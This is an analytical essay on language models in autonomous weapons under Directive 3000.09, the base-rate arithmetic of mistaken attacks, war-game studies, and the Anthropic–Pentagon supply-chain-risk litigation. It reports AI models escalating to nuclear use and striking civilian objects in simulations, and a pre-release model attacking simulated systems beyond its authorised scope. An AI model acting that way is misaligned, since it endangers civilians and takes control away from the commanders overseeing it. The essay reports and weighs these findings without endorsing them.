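The US military's rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. It may track objects, point out possible targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, as a homing missile does. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

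Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specific the operator's choice of target is. If an operator picks out a particular column of enemy tanks, a missile that homes in on the column is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres, the drone is autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a type of target and the drone selects which objects to attack.

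The directive also counts a weapon as autonomous if a person supervises it and can stop it, as long as it need not wait for approval. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons more narrowly, as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches is autonomous under the directive, but perhaps not fully autonomous by Amodei's description. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap. A contract that excludes fully autonomous weapons therefore needs to define them.

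### Where a language model could fit

Recognition software for weapons is usually narrow. For example, a program trained on pictures of vehicles might take a camera image and return a label, such as "tank" or "truck", with a confidence score. It can run on a small computer aboard a drone. Testers know what kind of input it will receive and which labels it can return, so they can count its errors by vehicle type, distance and weather.

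A language model accepts almost any text, and many models accept images too. It can return almost any answer, and the answer may change when someone rewords the question. The largest models run in data centres, so a weapon that relied on one would need a communications link, which an enemy could jam. Language models are appealing because they can combine different kinds of information, which a program that only labels vehicles cannot do. For example, a model might use a commander's orders, a local report and drone footage to infer that a truck outside a clinic is delivering medicine.

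Suppose a drone detects a truck. A language model could summarise earlier reports about the area, suggest what the truck is, rank it against other possible targets, or recommend a weapon. It could also turn a commander's written order into settings for the drone's software. In all these roles, a person can still decide whether to attack. The weapon becomes fully autonomous only if it acts on the model's choice without a person making that decision.

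A language model can influence who gets killed even when a person must approve each target. If it lists fifty targets and an officer approves each one within seconds, the officer has formally selected them and the weapon remains semi-autonomous. For this reason, Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a "human in the loop" is too weak a safeguard. They want staff to be able to reject a recommendation, see which model and data produced it, and pass ambiguous cases to a higher level. They also want no model output to trigger an attack directly. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, so it doesn't show whether officers under pressure would use these powers.

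The Pentagon says it keeps language models in advisory roles. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents on 25 June 2026 to support battle management and targeting, and an official said that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The same report describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure, that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*. It describes a possible future and is not evidence that such systems exist or work.

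### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the directive, the people who command or operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that this wording did not change between the 2012 and 2023 editions and has been central to the US position in talks at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association says the 2023 edition still does not define "appropriate levels". The rule does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise enough judgement by deciding where, when and against what type of target to release a weapon.

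The directive therefore permits autonomous weapons, with or without language models. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises it for making it easier to keep developing them, as long as the Pentagon follows existing law, its own processes and its ethical principles. The directive applies only to the Department of Defense. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, notes that this leaves out the CIA, which has played an active role in drone attacks abroad. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. The second exclusion probably covers a language model that ranks targets in an intelligence office, even if officers nearly always follow its ranking.

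The Department of Defense's written testing rules are demanding. They require realistic tests against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures, and an analysis of unexpected behaviour. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get more input from an operator. After any change to the weapon, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

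Some of these rules would be hard to meet with a language model. Military staff must be able to understand, audit and explain the technology, but a model's written explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. Testers must also show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct unintended behaviour. If a recognition program misidentifies a vehicle, engineers can retrain it on new pictures of that vehicle and then retest it on all the other vehicles. Correcting one behaviour in a general-purpose language model may change many others, and nobody can list them all for retesting.

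Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before operational use. They check, among other things, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test plans and later the results, and the legal review. A substantial change to the algorithms requires a new review. If a supplier replaced its language model twice a year, officials would have to decide each time whether the new model differed substantially from the old one.

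Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review, and neither do certain supervised defences that attack equipment, such as systems that intercept missiles aimed at a base or a crewed ship. They must still undergo testing. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It also assigns an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Those thresholds may exist in unpublished documents, but neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has said publicly how reliable a language model would need to be.

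The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and requires a review every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the order could signal a major change in policy. The deadline was 3 September, but a revised directive does not appear to be public, so the rules described here are from 2023.

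### Why 99% accuracy may mean that half the attacks are wrong

Suppose a weapon examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are lawful targets, and classifies 99% of targets and 99% of non-targets correctly. It flags 99 of the 100 targets, but also 1% of the 9,900 non-targets, which is another 99 vehicles. If it attacks everything it flags, half its attacks are on non-targets.

In general, the share of wrong attacks is (1 − *p*)*f* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*], where *p* is the fraction of objects that are targets, *s* is the share of targets the weapon recognises, and *f* is the share of non-targets it flags by mistake. When targets are rare, *f* matters far more than overall accuracy. To keep wrong attacks to 1% here, the weapon could flag only one of the 9,900 non-targets, so *f* would have to be about one in 10,000. To show this, testers would have to run the weapon on about 30,000 independent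 non-targets without a mistake, by the calculation used for the hospital's drug doses.

The same weapon does much better where targets are common. If 5,000 of the 10,000 objects are targets, it flags 4,950 of them and 50 non-targets, so 1% of its attacks are wrong. Commanders can therefore make a weapon safer by limiting it to an area where nearly every vehicle belongs to the enemy. A test in such an area would greatly understate the share of attacks that would be wrong in a town.

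A second sensor can greatly reduce mistaken attacks. Suppose it is also right 99% of the time on both targets and non-targets, makes its mistakes independently of the first, and must agree before the weapon fires. It confirms 98 of the 99 flagged targets and about one of the 99 flagged non-targets, so about 1% of attacks are on non-targets. However, the weapon now misses two targets instead of one.

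A second sensor loses most of its benefit if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A camera and a heat sensor might both mistake a tractor with a hot engine for a military vehicle. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 50 non-targets remain, and a third of the attacks are on non-targets. Asking the same language model twice is an especially weak check because both answers come from the same training.

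Human reviewers also need to judge independently. Examining all 198 flagged objects at one minute each would take more than three hours. A reviewer who examines them all and is right 95% of the time would approve 94 targets and five non-targets. A busy reviewer who examines only one in five and approves the rest without looking would approve about 80 non-targets.

| Check before the weapon fires | Targets attacked | Non-targets attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
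|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| Second sensor with independent errors | 98 | 1 | 1% |
| Second sensor that repeats half the false alarms | 98 | 50 | 34% |
| Person who studies every flag | 94 | 5 | 5% |
| Person who studies one flag in five | 98 | 80 | 45% |

These figures are illustrative, and a real weapon could perform differently. An enemy would also try to worsen its performance by using decoys or disguising military vehicles as civilian ones. If soldiers start moving in ambulances, a weapon trained on last month's footage may fail to find them, or engineers may retrain it in a way that endangers real ambulances.

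### What have war games and targeting tests found?

Most public experiments on language models and war test policy choices, such as whether to negotiate or attack. In an early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of a model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyber attack. All five models escalated at times, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

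That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with teams simulated by a language model in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The simulated teams' strategies were broadly similar to the experts', but their individual actions differed significantly and could be more aggressive. This supports caution about replacing a commander with a model, although the experts' choices were not necessarily right.

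Newer models still used extreme options in simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The models also reasoned in detail about deception and their opponents' beliefs, so simple incompetence is a poor explanation. They may have treated the crisis as a game to win because no real lives were at stake.

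*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines decisions closer to targeting. It counts how often GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose to strike civilian objects in 90 simulated conflicts. All three models did so, but Llama averaged about 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.9, so one model's results don't reliably predict another's.

None of these experiments measures *f*, the share of non-targets that a weapon would attack by mistake. The models chose actions after reading text descriptions, whereas a weapon has to interpret noisy images or radar signals from a moving vehicle, often while an enemy tries to fool it. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. The war games are more relevant to a system that decides whether to attack at all, because that decision depends on orders, context and the likely harm to civilians. Developers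 have also since replaced all of the tested models.

More recent evidence comes from software work. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and the AI Security Institute saw a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attack simulated systems that nobody had asked it to attack. A weapon must likewise stay within the area and purpose its commander set. Software work is very different from combat, and developers report better results with later models, but these findings concern the strongest models of 2026 and describe the type of failure that Directive 3000.09 is meant to prevent.

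### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid on the same events. Some students also followed wrong advice from the aid although their instruments contradicted it.

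Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Brief training might therefore make operators more confident in the system without making them much better at noticing its errors.

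Neither experiment used trained soldiers or put lives at stake, and neither involved a language model that could generate arguments for its recommendation. Experienced crews might do better, or might do worse under fire. Friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggest that training alone is not enough. US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew had little time to question it.

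Patriot contains no language model, so the incident is not evidence about Claude or ChatGPT, though it does bear on the table above. The crew could refuse to fire, but they depended on Patriot for both the classification and much of the information they would have needed to doubt it. Such a human check is closer to the second sensor that makes the same mistakes as the first than to an independent reviewer.

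### Can the Pentagon test for itself?

Missy Cummings, a former Navy combat pilot, argues that language models are too prone to error for warfare and that people need to oversee every military use of AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic challenges Pentagon fines after refusal to let its technology be used* (2026). She criticises AI companies for overstating what their products can do. Amodei also doubts that today's systems can replace the judgement of trained troops.

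One reply to developers who say their models are unready is that the Pentagon can test the models itself. It has weapons ranges, recordings from its own sensors, secret information about enemy countermeasures, and trained crews, while a developer has almost none of these. The White House also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, and plans for a test range. A good military test of the finished weapon should count for more than a supplier's general impression of its model.

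The Pentagon's new programme emphasises testing in use. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt, which will prepare the way for the command. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the military will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders promised that systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They plan to expand or cut systems based on the evidence. The plans concern drones and robots in general, so they do not show that the Pentagon intends to put language models in charge of weapons.

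Combat is a poor place to measure how often a weapon attacks the wrong target. On a range, testers place every vehicle and know which ones are targets. After a real strike, investigators may not be able to reach the site or tell what the weapon destroyed, and the mistake may go unreported. Combat can show that a drone flies, survives jamming and hits what it aims at, but is much less reliable for showing whether it aimed at the right thing. Testing in combat also fits poorly with Directive 3000.09, which requires senior approval before operational use but not before tests, because a first trial in combat is arguably both.

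The testers may also have mixed motives. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (National Law Review) reports that the office leading the project will both recommend how much the military invests in autonomy and handle developmental testing. A separate task force would do the operational testing. Under the 2023 directive, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who does not run weapons programmes, evaluates whether the weapons the director's office oversees meet the standard. Keeping that role matters more when leaders want quick results. Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the new command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

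Supporters of autonomy can also argue that autonomous weapons should be compared with human crews, since tired or frightened soldiers attack the wrong targets too. This is a good argument against requiring a perfect machine. If a weapon made fewer serious mistakes than a trained crew with the same information and time, keeping the crew in charge would lead to more deaths. But average error rates don't measure how often errors happen together. Soldiers make different mistakes from one another, and a soldier who notices one can warn the rest. If a thousand drones run the same model, a flaw or an enemy trick that causes one to make a mistake can cause them all to make it at the same time.

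Another argument for autonomy is speed. A missile that travels at 1,000 metres a second and comes into view 20 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If ten arrive together, a sailor who must approve each interception has two seconds for each, so requiring approval could sink the ship. Directive 3000.09 already allows for such defences, and a machine attacking missiles over open sea is unlikely to mistake civilians for targets.

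But this argument gives little support for using language models in such weapons. A ship can intercept missiles with radar and narrow software, which respond faster than a large general model and are easier to test. Language models are most useful when the decision depends on context, such as whether a truck is delivering medicine. Those decisions usually allow more time, and a person can add the most to them. A developer could therefore exclude its language model from fully autonomous weapons without denying that a warship needs automatic defences.

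### How far public evidence supports the claim

Public evidence supports the weaker version of Anthropic's claim, that nobody has shown language models to be reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own. Models have behaved unpredictably in simulated crises and chosen civilian targets in simulated conflicts, and the strongest models of 2026 have exceeded their instructions in software tests. An autonomous weapon must rarely err even when targets are scarce, so these findings are a sound reason to withhold approval until someone produces better results.

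The stronger claim is that current models have been tried in this role and fail, or that they would make more mistakes than people. Public experiments can't establish this. Testers would need to connect a particular model to the sensors and weapon it would use, and run it on recorded and live scenes with realistic jamming and realistic numbers of civilians and decoys. Crews would need to judge the same scenes in the same amount of time, with and without the model's advice. The Pentagon may have run such tests, and Anthropic may have relevant results of its own, but neither has published any. According to Amodei, the Pentagon did not take up Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability.

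Much of such a test would have to stay secret, because an enemy could use the details to design better decoys. The Pentagon could still publish how many targets and non-targets the test included and how often the model and the crews attacked the wrong ones.

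## What did Anthropic and the Pentagon dispute, and what have the courts decided?

Anthropic and the Pentagon spent the winter of 2025–26 arguing over a contract term instead of testing Claude together. The Pentagon wanted the contract to allow all lawful uses of the model, and Anthropic wanted two exceptions. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. A judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

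### How the talks broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and officials had not treated either limit as a security risk.

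That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Under Secretary for Research and Engineering Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December until 4 March.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand department-wide policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Any concession to Anthropic would now be an exception to that policy.

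Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

They met on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a court filing, and the government does not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

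Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and to keep Claude available in the meantime. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

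The formal paperwork began on 2 March, the next business day, when Michael wrote a four-page memorandum explaining the risk. On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations under both laws. He found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's formal notice the same day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

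### Two exclusions, one objection

Anthropic excluded fully autonomous weapons because it judged that the technology was not ready, which is why Amodei offered joint research. He did not object to all autonomy in weapons, and he called partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy.

Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly on principle, and he believes the practices he objected to are legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record may reveal little, such as that a phone spent an hour near a church. According to Amodei, powerful AI can combine millions of these records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He did not object to lawful foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. He also warned about over-collection,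 but fixing that would not have resolved this objection.

A promise to obey the law could not satisfy either exclusion, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons and, if Amodei is right about purchased data, current law permits much of the surveillance. The exclusions therefore mattered most for lawful uses, and an "all lawful uses" term would have removed them for those uses.

The Pentagon answered the two exclusions together. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael wrote in his memorandum that any limit on warfighting beyond those in law gave Anthropic an "operational veto". On this view, a supplier should not restrict the armed forces where Congress has not, whatever its reasons.

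"Veto" is a strong word for a limit both parties know in advance. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov nor switch it off, and the Pentagon could buy a different model. But the complaint has some force where the contract is vague. Someone has to decide whether a search of 50,000 phone records is "mass" surveillance, or whether a ship's gun is fully autonomous when a sailor can stop it. If the contract doesn't settle this, an officer may have to ask a lawyer or the supplier in the middle of an operation.

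### Did Anthropic ask to approve operations?

Michael claimed in the memorandum that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained this claim in a court declaration on 24 March, writing that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, described this as an offer to allow exceptions and found no evidence that the company had sought any other control over operations.

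Both descriptions could fit the same conversation. The phone call would have mattered only for uses that the contract already excluded, so allowing exceptions by phone would have made the ban less strict. But it would still have given a company executive a say in a particular operation while officers waited for an answer. The Pentagon had good reason to dislike that procedure and could have accepted the ban without it, but it objected to the ban as well.

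The other contested episode concerns an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court media reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote, based on one executive's remark to a software vendor, that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use, and the government does not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designations, that Anthropic had no objection.

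The appeals court in Washington gave the episode more weight. It cited a dispute over whether the contract barred this use, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court's account is hard to reconcile with Michael's own memorandum, in which he called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. If he was right, Anthropic had no contractual ground for objecting, though the executive may have been uneasy or misinformed. The executive's remark could still have worried a commander who depended on the company for the next model.

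### The Defense Production Act threat

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Hegseth warned that he might use the act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force the company to supply Claude without the two limits. He chose the supply chain designation instead, so no court has had to decide whether the act could compel a developer to drop its usage policy or retrain a model.

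Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. Lin agreed and counted the threat as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

Whether the threats conflict depends on the risk the Pentagon had in mind. In his memorandum, Michael described a "hostile party" that might disable its own software during a war. An official who believed that would not force the company to keep supplying the software. The threats are easier to reconcile if officials worried only that Anthropic's openly stated limits might block a lawful order, because they would then want Claude without the limits or not at all.

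### Why there were two cases

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agencies a broader power to exclude risky suppliers and subcontractors. The Yale Journal on Regulation calls the 2018 law rarely used and notes that the Pentagon chose it over ordinary procurement channels. Lawfare explains that Anthropic had to challenge the two designations separately because challenges under section 4713 go straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

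The first rulings differed. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case before her continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict (MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*). From then on, defence contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work, but Anthropic could serve other agencies.

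Government lawyers had backed away from Hegseth's announcement. They told Lin that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from writing software for a military system with Claude under a general licence, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### The California ruling

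On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She decided by summary judgment, meaning without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute.

Anthropic's main claim was that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Lin asked whether the company's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and found plenty of evidence in officials' statements that it was. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

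The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal the day after the designation. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract permitted. Lin pointed out that, by that reasoning, accepting all lawful uses would not have protected the company.

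Government lawyers also cited an internal message in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater". But a news site published the message on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, and nothing in the record suggested that officials had seen it earlier.

On due process, Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. This mattered because Michael had misunderstood the technology when he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic could have explained in a letter that it has no access to a deployed model. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of the next one a week later, and by the summer the government no longer relied on it.

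Under the definition in section 3252, the danger must come from an "adversary" who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms, which was a further problem for the Pentagon. She reasoned that the definition would no longer limit officials if it covered any company they found too stubborn or arrogant to trust.

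Officials had also skipped legally required steps. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully, so the ruling gives Anthropic no right to sell Claude to the military with its usage limits. It protects the company from further punishment for refusing the Pentagon's terms, such as a permanent ban at agencies that have nothing to do with war or a boycott by every defence contractor. The government conceded that no statute authorised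 the boycott.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Under section 4713, a supply chain risk exists if "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to interfere with how it works. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", read alongside the words around it, implies a hostile act. The majority disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. RedState reports that Katsas went further and called manipulation by Anthropic a "certainty".

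The majority then asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably see a danger in this. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges required only that the Pentagon's determination be reasonable and, because national security was involved, resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour. They relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and on the concerns Anthropic had raised about the overseas operation. Katsas concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

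The first event is weak evidence for that fear because it involved the commercial version of Claude. Lin found that the two disputed limits on Claude Gov were only contractual, so no court has found that Anthropic trained the military version to enforce them. The majority was also concerned with later models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, and the court thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

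The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company contest it. On retaliation, it found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when the company finally refused the term (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

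Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read section 4713, like section 3252, as requiring malicious intent and concluded that it did not authorise the designation, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's ruling, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

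The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "adversary" in the 2010 law and "any person" in the 2018 law. But that change concerns who may create a risk, not what they must do to create it. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate change that affects how a product works, the phrase "maliciously introduce unwanted function" seems redundant, because introducing such a function would count even without malice. The majority replied that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and does not always imply bad intent, according to the National Law Review. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats.

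The majority's definition would also cover nearly every commercial language model, because developers train their models to refuse some requests. The rest of the statute protects other suppliers by requiring the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But this requirement offers little protection if courts review those findings as lightly as the D.C. Circuit did here.

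### Where the two rulings conflict

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| View of the technology | Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, and the Pentagon tests each new one | Anthropic decides through training what a model will refuse |
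| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, the Associated Press reported. The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, because one law can require a hostile motive while the other does not. They are harder to reconcile on the constitutional claims, because the courts examined the same few weeks and disagreed about why the Pentagon acted.

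Katsas and Lin both argued from timing. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic's advocacy was too old to explain the sudden designation, and Lin reasoned the same about the usage limits. The new development in late February was Anthropic's final refusal, which it gave in a public statement that also criticised the Pentagon's position. The timing therefore cannot show whether the refusal or the publicity provoked the designation.

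Michael's memorandum is better evidence because it records his reasons. It lists the contract terms first, but also the company's hostility in the press, which makes "no causal connection" look too strong. The Pentagon may still have been ready to remove Claude over the contract alone, so the burden of proof matters. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. It may also matter that the courts reviewed different actions. A contract dispute could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it hardly explains a ban at every federal agency.

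Anthropic cannot interfere with Claude Gov during an operation, but it influences what each new version will refuse, so the two views of the technology are more compatible than they look.

The practical question is whether the Pentagon's tests would reveal an unwelcome refusal before deployment. Lin noted that the Pentagon had offered no evidence that its tests of new models would miss a problem. The Pentagon had also audited its existing Anthropic software and did not claim to have found tampering. As with the hospital's drug doses, a few hundred clean trials cannot rule out a rare failure, and a commander might find even rare refusals unacceptable. But that problem affects every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box".

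The D.C. Circuit's reasoning gives developers an awkward incentive. Training a model to respect a usage restriction is a more effective safeguard than relying on a contract, but it also gives the Pentagon clearer evidence of manipulation. A company that withholds its model from the military does not manipulate the Pentagon's systems, but it loses the Pentagon's business.

### Where the litigation stands

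Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's requirements for notice and response. The majority had excused those shortfalls because it concluded that an earlier hearing would not have changed his decision. Lin had rejected a similar argument about section 3252, reasoning that Hegseth might have changed his mind with more complete information.

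The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for the case lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, from retired senior officers, and from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities.
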